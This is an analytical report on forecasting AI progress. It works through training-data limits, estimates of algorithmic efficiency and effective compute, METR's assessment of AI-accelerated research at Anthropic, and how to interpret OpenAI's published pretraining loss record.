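Filtering removes text that contributes little, such as spam and garbled pages. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, filtering out 90% of the raw web text produced the best model. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helps mainly when the dataset is noisy. They also found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language.

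A stricter filter leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it more often. Suppose the developer has 100 trillion tokens and wants to train on 400 trillion. Keeping 40% of the tokens means training for ten epochs, which is equivalent to 311 trillion new tokens by the formula above. Keeping 10% means 40 epochs, equivalent to 149 trillion. The stricter filter is therefore better only if its text is more than twice as useful per token. Patel and Han argue that very large, heavily overtrained models may do better with a looser filter for this reason.

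Models can also write text for training, called synthetic text. It could be plentiful, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on the output of other models may drift away from the way people write and become more uniform, which is called model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues list two remedies, using more varied text and mixing in human writing. They also note that synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics and programming.

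Small models can do well on synthetic text alone. The newsletter *Generating persistent, editable 3D worlds* describes how the company Pleias trained a model of 321 million parameters on fewer than 200 billion synthetic tokens, derived from Wikipedia articles, and got the best results in its size class. The final training runs for this model and a smaller one took only 1,000 H100-hours, excluding the computation used to train and run the models that wrote the text. The result doesn't show whether synthetic text would work as well for frontier models. Nobody has published a good comparison at that scale between generating new versions of a small high-quality collection and repeating the original.

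### Images, private messages and paid experts

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web holds the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, counting an image or a second of video as 30 tokens. In a broader study of limits to scaling, also from 2024, Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, tripling the supply delays exhaustion by about 15 months. Epoch AI still expected power and chips to limit training runs before data did, since its estimate of the data available in 2030 ranged from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens.

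Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps 2,000 trillion more tokens. Training on them would delay running out of text by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy, and the text is split among competing companies.

Paying people to write ordinary text is too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers pay for expert knowledge instead. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the revenue of Snorkel AI, which sells such data, rose 18-fold in a year. In one project, specialists at a New York cancer hospital wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and the company tested and refined them on 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified a type of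 cancer with 93% accuracy, though those 3,200 records would add almost nothing to a token count.

### Tasks with answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them. With 10,000 tasks, 1,000 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, a model generates 100 billion tokens to learn from, none of them taken from the stock of human text. The scores add information the model didn't have before about which of its attempts were right.

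The gains can be large, as in Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, and can continue for a long time. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model improved steadily over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, gaining a similar amount each time the number of steps was multiplied by the same factor. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for that change. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects this was because Anthropic adopted the same method later, though others credit AI coding agents.

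If a model succeeds at every attempt at a task, or fails at every attempt, the training program has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. The number of useful tasks therefore depends on the model. Tasks run out as models improve, so developers need new and harder ones.

### Why a token count is a poor measure

Even the token count is uncertain. Common methods of splitting text produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte, so the same collection can have two and a half times as many tokens at one company as at another. A published total may also include repeated text. A training run on 40 trillion tokens could be one pass through 40 trillion tokens or four passes through 10 trillion, and duplicate pages that the developer failed to remove count as new text.

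The amount of training data also doesn't show how relevant the data is to a given task. Patel and Han trained small models on public collections from different years. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, an older collection of only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The test consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and much of the Pile probably didn't help with those. The models trained on the Pile might have done better on a test of patents or code.

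The number of pretraining tokens doesn't account for what a model learned from its own attempts at tasks, so two models pretrained on the same text can differ greatly in ability.

### How much algorithmic progress is really better data

Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the name slightly misleading because better data also reduces the compute needed. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has helped far more than most recent changes to models and training methods. It makes exceptions for reinforcement learning with checkable answers and for mid-training, an intermediate stage, but adds that both depend heavily on their datasets.

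The most direct evidence is an experiment by Patel and Han. They trained combinations of each year's public model recipe and public text collection, from GPT-2 with OpenWebText to OLMo-2 with UltraFineWeb, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models between 2019 and 2025. The newest recipe with the newest text improved on the oldest pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so the two gains should not be multiplied together, which would give 44-fold.

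*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested important changes to language models by removing them, and found that most brought small gains that didn't depend on scale. Together, these gains came to less than tenfold.

The main objection is that Patel and Han's experiments were small. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A small model has little spare capacity for useless text, so careful selection may help it more than it would help a large one. Many changes to models were also meant to keep very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and experiments with small models measure almost none of that benefit.

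The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* classified the advances in the speedrun and found that changes to the model's architecture contributed most. This is good evidence that architecture still matters, but it can't show that architecture matters more than data, because every contestant trains on the same text.

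Better data probably accounts for a large share of the gains at small scale, but its share at the frontier is unknown. The share matters to forecasters because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Selecting better from a fixed archive must eventually stop producing gains, so a trend built on it may not last. The trend could also speed up for a while, because choosing data largely means running many experiments, which AI systems may soon do faster than people.

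### Where data is still scarce

The world total does not show shortages of particular kinds of data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine as areas where data is short. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. If its share of tokens is the same, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, less than half the number Llama 3 was trained on. Text in other languages can fill part of the gap, according to research reviewed in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Training robots requires records of physical movement, which the web barely has, so the start-up Mecka AI recruits people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines.

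Tasks that no program can score are harder to supply. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* (August 2026) reports the views of Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to build specialised datasets. Ho argues that most work depends on its context. A developer can record how a skilled person did a job, but it is hard to know whether a different approach would have worked better or worse, and reinforcement learning needs that comparison. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting data for such work, and has a business interest in their doing so. One of Ho's first products covers complex bioinformatics analyses, on which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before GPT-6, succeeded about 30% of the time.

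Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, suggests with only about 40% confidence that models are becoming more specialised for this reason, improving in programming and mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse.

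## How better algorithms change what a unit of computation buys

Developers need less computation each year to reach the same performance, but estimates of the saving vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the published range as 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years, one FLOP would achieve what 27 did at the start under the low estimate, and what 216,000 did under the high one. This spread makes algorithmic progress the least certain factor in the chain from power to capability.

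### Two ways to measure the same improvement

Effective compute is physical training compute times an efficiency multiplier, *a*. This multiplier is the number of FLOP that a reference year's methods would have needed for each FLOP the developer used. If last year's methods would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to produce a model as good as one trained this year with 10^25 FLOP, then *a* is 6 relative to last year.

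Effective compute is a product of several factors, so its yearly growth is the growth in each factor multiplied together. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computation per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in hardware spending and a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The result is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They also cite a 6-fold efficiency gain, which would make the result 22.5.

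The multiplier itself can be measured as less compute for the same performance or as more performance for the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, connect the two with a straight line:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

*S* is a model's capability score, *k* is how much the score rises with training compute *C*, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. If better methods raise *b* by Δ*b* in a year, a model trained with the same compute scores Δ*b* higher. A developer who only wants last year's score can instead reduce ln *C* by Δ*b*/*k*, which divides the compute by

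$$e^{\Delta b / k}$$

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297 a year. Each year, better methods therefore added about 0.3 units to the score at fixed compute, or cut the compute needed for a fixed score about 6-fold. A gain of 0.3 units is roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The best models' scores rose by 0.55 units a year, and the 0.25 units that better methods don't explain correspond to 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute.

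The compute saving at a fixed score is much less certain than the gain at fixed compute, because the saving depends on *k* in an exponent. The plausible range was 1-fold to 50-fold for the saving and 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for the gain. A forecaster who only needs the next model's score is better off using the gain at fixed compute.

### Where 3×, 6× and 60× come from

The usual figure of 3-fold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and other researchers. It fitted a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, allowing the compute needed for a given loss to fall over time. That compute halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Growth in physical compute still contributed more to the improvement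 over those years than better algorithms did.

The 6-fold estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho and colleagues gave each of 179 models a capability score, based on 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families, all Meta's Llama models, had enough data, and each contained four models.

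| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly saving, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly saving, most efficient models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

Twelve models determine the slope for the whole industry. A low *k* means compute did little to raise scores, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

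The last column follows the models with the highest *b* at each date rather than those with the highest score. These may come from different companies, because a company can take the lead in capability by using a great deal of compute with an ordinary recipe. The central estimate for the most efficient models was 9-fold a year.

Scher's 2025 estimate, at the top of Barnett's range, measures how quickly later models match earlier ones with less training compute. Scher grouped models by their score on a common index and tracked the least compute used to reach each score over time. The median reduction across scores was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which may have used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median unchanged.

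But the results for individual scores ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on a few extreme values. Scher's best guess, which took other evidence into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The 60-fold figure is better treated as the upper end of one method's results than as an estimate to extrapolate from.

Genewein and colleagues also cite falling prices for running models. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year by one estimate and 13-fold by another. For open models, better algorithms alone accounted for about a 3-fold fall. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers explain much of the difference, so price trends overstate algorithmic progress.

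### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because studies measure different things. The reasoning methods that cut the pretraining a model needs by roughly a factor of ten count as progress in a study of benchmark scores, but not in a study of pretraining loss. A gain of that size, spread over two years, multiplies each year's saving by about 3.2.

Part of this saving comes from moving computation from training to when the model is used. A reasoning model generates many more tokens before it answers, so it takes more compute to run. If a developer trains a model with a tenth of the compute but each answer then takes ten times as much, the training estimate shows a 10-fold gain that heavy users of the model would hardly notice.

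Catching up is also easier than leading, so catch-up estimates can overstate algorithmic progress. Suppose the first model to reach some score takes 10^26 FLOP, although the best methods of the time could have done it with 3 × 10^25. A year later, another company reaches the same score with 10^25. The catch-up estimate is a 10-fold improvement, but the best available methods improved only 3-fold, and the remaining factor of 3.3 came from the first company's inefficiency.

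Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also exaggerate the measured savings in computation. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP writes the text for a model trained with 10^24, counting only the second run gives a hundredfold saving. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could, but companies often don't disclose distillation, and they thought that even OpenAI's o3 might be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models and adding Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family lowered their central estimate slightly, to 5-fold, so whether distillation raises or lowers the estimate depends on the method.

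Tuning to benchmarks pushes up estimates of algorithmic progress. Developers of later models know which tests others will use, and some of the questions may have leaked into the training text. A later model can then match an earlier one's score without matching its general ability.

The right estimate depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. Something like 3-fold to 10-fold a year is a reasonable range for predicting the best model a company can build with next year's chips, at least for the period before AI did much of the research. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting when an existing capability will need much less compute. It matters for Barnett's subject, a ban on training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. If catching up is 10-fold a year, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today falls to a limit of 10^26 within a year.

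### Improvements that are worth more at larger scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, is the main evidence against this. They started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The changes they tested in small models explained a gain of less than 10-fold, and they estimated that other known changes would explain less than another 10-fold. These gains multiply to less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

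They found most of the missing gain in the switch from LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, to transformers, which nearly all developers use today. When they trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage increased with compute. By extrapolating this trend to the largest models of 2023 and adding estimates from other research, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from this switch. Small models had therefore improved far more slowly than the standard estimate implied. Nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a 2023 frontier model, so the large-scale part of the result is untested.

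A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the part of the loss that a developer can remove is *A*/*C^p* with an old method and *B*/*C^q* with a new one. The saving *g* is the number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{A}{(gC)^p} = \frac{B}{C^q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/p} C^{\,q/p-1}$$

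If the exponents *p* and *q* are equal, *C* drops out and the new method saves the same proportion at every size. If *q* is larger, the saving grows with compute.

For example, let a new method be worth 2× in a run of 10^21 FLOP and 20× in a run of 10^25. The saving grows 10-fold while compute grows 10,000-fold, so it is proportional to *C*^0.25:

| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Saving | Effective compute (FLOP) |
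|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.63× | 6.3 × 10^18 |
| 10^21 | 2× | 2 × 10^21 |
| 10^23 | 6.3× | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 | 20× | 2 × 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 63× | 6.3 × 10^28 |

A researcher who measured the new method's saving at 10^21 FLOP and applied it to a run of 10^25 FLOP would underestimate effective compute by a factor of ten. A researcher who tested the method at 10^19 FLOP would reject it, because the old method does better at that scale. This is a reason to be careful with the experiments by Patel and Han, whose largest runs used no more than 10^19 FLOP.

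Scale dependence also makes it hard to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute to past progress. If the largest run in the example grows 4.5-fold a year, the saving from the new method grows about 1.46-fold a year (4.5^0.25), even with no new inventions. A study that compares each year's best model with the old method would count this growth as continuing algorithmic progress, although it would end if compute stopped growing.

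Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a method of this kind would change *k* as well as *b* in their equation, and that the compute saving might grow faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They did not have enough data to test this, so for their 6-fold estimate they assumed it does not happen.

### Research needs chips and people

Researchers find better methods by thinking of changes, writing code and running experiments. The experiments take compute, so physical compute also affects how fast the multiplier grows. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered what it would mean for AI to speed up a company's staff. A model from that work, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts, is

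$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is R&D compute. Quadrupling only the labour speeds up progress 2.1-fold, and quadrupling only the compute speeds it up 1.9-fold. Quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and they may not hold when one input grows far more than the other.

In the model, a forecaster who treats the two factors of effective compute as independent will underestimate the effect of a chip shortage. Suppose that without a shortage, efficiency would improve 6-fold in a year and the largest training run would grow 4.5-fold, so effective compute would grow 27-fold. A shortage then halves both R&D compute (*K*) and the size of the run. The run now grows only 2.25-fold, and a forecaster who still expects a 6-fold efficiency gain predicts 13.5-fold growth in effective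 compute. But halving *K* slows software progress to 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of its former rate, so efficiency improves only 6^0.73, or about 3.7-fold, and effective compute grows about 8-fold.

AI systems now do some research work, but how much is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a more informative, controlled comparison. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each participant eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.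 This was a pilot on one task, and it measured the gain over using an older model rather than over working without AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

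METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

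When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump, at the Mythos model of April 2026, with no lasting change in the rate. Unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

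METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The twofold figure therefore rests partly on METR's judgement. The public scores support an acceleration of some size but provide much less evidence about its cause.

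### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress must come from better methods, so efficiency must grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute does not speed up, efficiency grows in proportion to the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of the factor for efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 for efficiency and gets 4 to 9 for labour.

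The calculation is easy to repeat with the figures above. Let training compute grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, and assume that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If overall progress speeds up by a factor *x*, efficiency must speed up by

$$y = \frac{x(\ln 4.5 + \ln 6) - \ln 4.5}{\ln 6}$$

and labour by *y*²:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of efficiency gains | Speed-up of labour | Efficiency gain in one year |
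|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 16× |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 22× |
| 2 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 160× |
| 3 | 4.7 | 22 | 4,400× |

Using METR's headline figure of 2 instead of its all-developer figure of 1.4 therefore raises the implied speed-up of labour from 3 to 8. The last column gives reason for caution about the higher figures, because a 160-fold efficiency gain in a year would be far outside the historical range and a 4,400-fold gain is hard to believe. Perhaps *k* has risen, so that each doubling of effective compute now adds more to the score, or some of the rise in scores doesn't reflect general ability.

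Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may have reached about tenfold, because each further improvement takes more work to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. A tenfold speed-up means that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone think, write and hold meetings ten times as fast. Redwood Research had used the same definition before METR's report, and Greenblatt thought at the time that even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected overall progress in 2026 to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

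Tadepalli objects that R&D compute probably did grow faster. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since otherwise they have to wait to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but R&D compute also includes the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half once growth in R&D compute is counted.

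The effect could be large. In the model above, a 2.8-fold speed-up in software progress requires 6.7 times the labour if R&D compute stays on its old trend, but only 3.8 times if R&D compute is twice that trend. Anthropic's total spending on compute rose sharply in 2026, but the total doesn't show how much went to experiments. Even if the objection is right, AI would still have contributed indirectly if its help was the reason Anthropic bought more chips for research.

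Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, separates two predictions in *Updates from METR report*: that AI will soon do all AI research without people, and that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses human ability. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an explosion.

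An explosion requires a loop in which better models supply more research labour, that labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. The first step looks much stronger than Davidson had expected, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have added a great deal of labour. If AI contributed less than METR thinks, something else must have made progress easier, such as more R&D compute or a greater return on each unit of research. The evidence that more labour produces more research is weaker. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without such growth. But a shortage of experiment compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

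Cotra is more alarmed, and calculates that a simple extrapolation of the compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes research can continue to speed up without a matching increase in compute. Davidson notes that this assumption may fail if many of the best improvements appear only at larger scales, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. However fast researchers worked, they would then have to wait for larger training runs before they could find and use those improvements. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

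## Loss, benchmark scores and task length as measures of the result

More effective compute lets a developer train a model that predicts text better, but forecasters want to know which tasks the model can do. Pretraining loss is only a partial guide. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. But GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

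### From predicting tokens to completing tasks

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that ten tokens in 1,000 tokens of code decide whether the program works, and that a model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.1 each time. A better model raises those ten probabilities to 0.5 and predicts the other 990 tokens no better. Its average loss is lower by

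$$\frac{10 \times \ln(0.5/0.1)}{1000} \approx 0.016$$

The chance of getting all ten tokens right rises from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand. Another model could achieve the same 0.016 reduction in loss by giving every correct token a 1.6% higher probability, but its programs would be almost as unlikely to work as before.

Measuring success on long tasks exaggerates small improvements in per-step reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks and under 1% of 500-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes 98% of the 20-step tasks and 61% of the 500-step tasks. The gain is modest on the 20-step tasks, but a new ability seems to appear suddenly on the 500-step tasks.

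Scoring rules can also produce jumps in benchmark results. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets no credit for raising the probability it assigns to the right answer from 20% to 29% if it assigns 30% to a wrong one, but it gets full marks at 31%.

Loss is a good predictor of task performance for models that were trained on the same text and have had only pretraining. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on tasks. On some tasks, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold.

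A forecaster can also predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks. This direct fit extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and the accuracy from it.

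Such fits need a benchmark on which models already get some answers right, so they can't be made for abilities that no model has yet. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

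Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Compression and prediction are equivalent because an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token that the model gives probability *p*. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10, so a file compressed with GPT-3.5's predictions would be about 30% larger than one compressed at the lower loss.

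Pachocki argues for loss as a shared measure on the grounds that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, no matter how much of the research AI does. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

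Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. They got rates of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year since, a ratio of 7.1. METR has since widened its estimate of the acceleration to between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

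Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out only months apart, and then by less than 0.01 over the 14 months to GPT-4o. The slower line's rate of 0.022 a year is an average of that drop and the nearly flat period after it, so it is a poor estimate of how much pretraining normally lowers loss in a year.

Predictions depend heavily on which slope is used, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one.

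### Why the loss began to fall faster

Four explanations are plausible and can all be true at once: larger training runs, better algorithms and data, fixes to a pretraining programme that had stalled, and research sped up by AI.

A rough calculation shows how much effective compute the fall would require. Take a drop from 0.88 to 0.76, about what the faster line gives in nine months. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the best split between parameters and text, the removable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to effective compute to the power −0.154. The required growth is then

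$$\left(\frac{0.88 - E}{0.76 - E}\right)^{1/0.154}$$

where *E* is the loss that no model can remove. Nobody outside OpenAI knows *E* for this code, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed *E* | Growth in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5× |
| 0.4 | 6.5× |
| 0.5 | 12× |
| 0.6 | 38× |

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows about 7-fold in nine months. If *E* is 0.4 or lower, ordinary growth would produce roughly the fall seen in 2026, and the flat years before it need explaining instead. If *E* is 0.6, something unusual happened in 2026. The table can't establish which is true, because the exponent comes from web text and 2022 methods, but it shows that a sevenfold change in slope doesn't necessarily mean a sevenfold change in the pace of research.

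gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, defends the stalled-programme explanation. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves room for another large training run of three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used the larger stock of chips it had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

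Anthropic's record fits this account, under which a company that had not stalled would have less catching up to do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4, 2026. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

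机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Larger runs therefore explain little of Anthropic's improvement, which must owe a lot to better methods and data, although the statement leaves out unreleased models. Three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, appear at the end of Anthropic's loss curve, and the November model has a much lower loss than the others.

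The timing suggests that AI-assisted research did not start the acceleration. The models at the February break came from research done largely in 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. Pachocki also says that an avalanche of pretraining discoveries may still be to come, perhaps as soon as 2027. AI could still have contributed more to the later models.

OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing more data. The most useful addition would be the one Raschka asked for, the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

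| Explanation | What the data should show | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | Old and new models lie on one curve of loss against FLOP | Training compute of all 13 models |
| Better algorithms and data | Newer models have a lower loss at equal FLOP | The same, plus small runs with each year's recipe |
| Repaired pretraining | A catch-up that ends, after which the slope flattens | Failed and unreleased runs from 2024 and 2025 |
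| AI-assisted research | Gains that grow as researchers use more and better AI | Who or what found each improvement, and when |

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that part of the shape could also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer method makes fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it can't explain a break in 2026.

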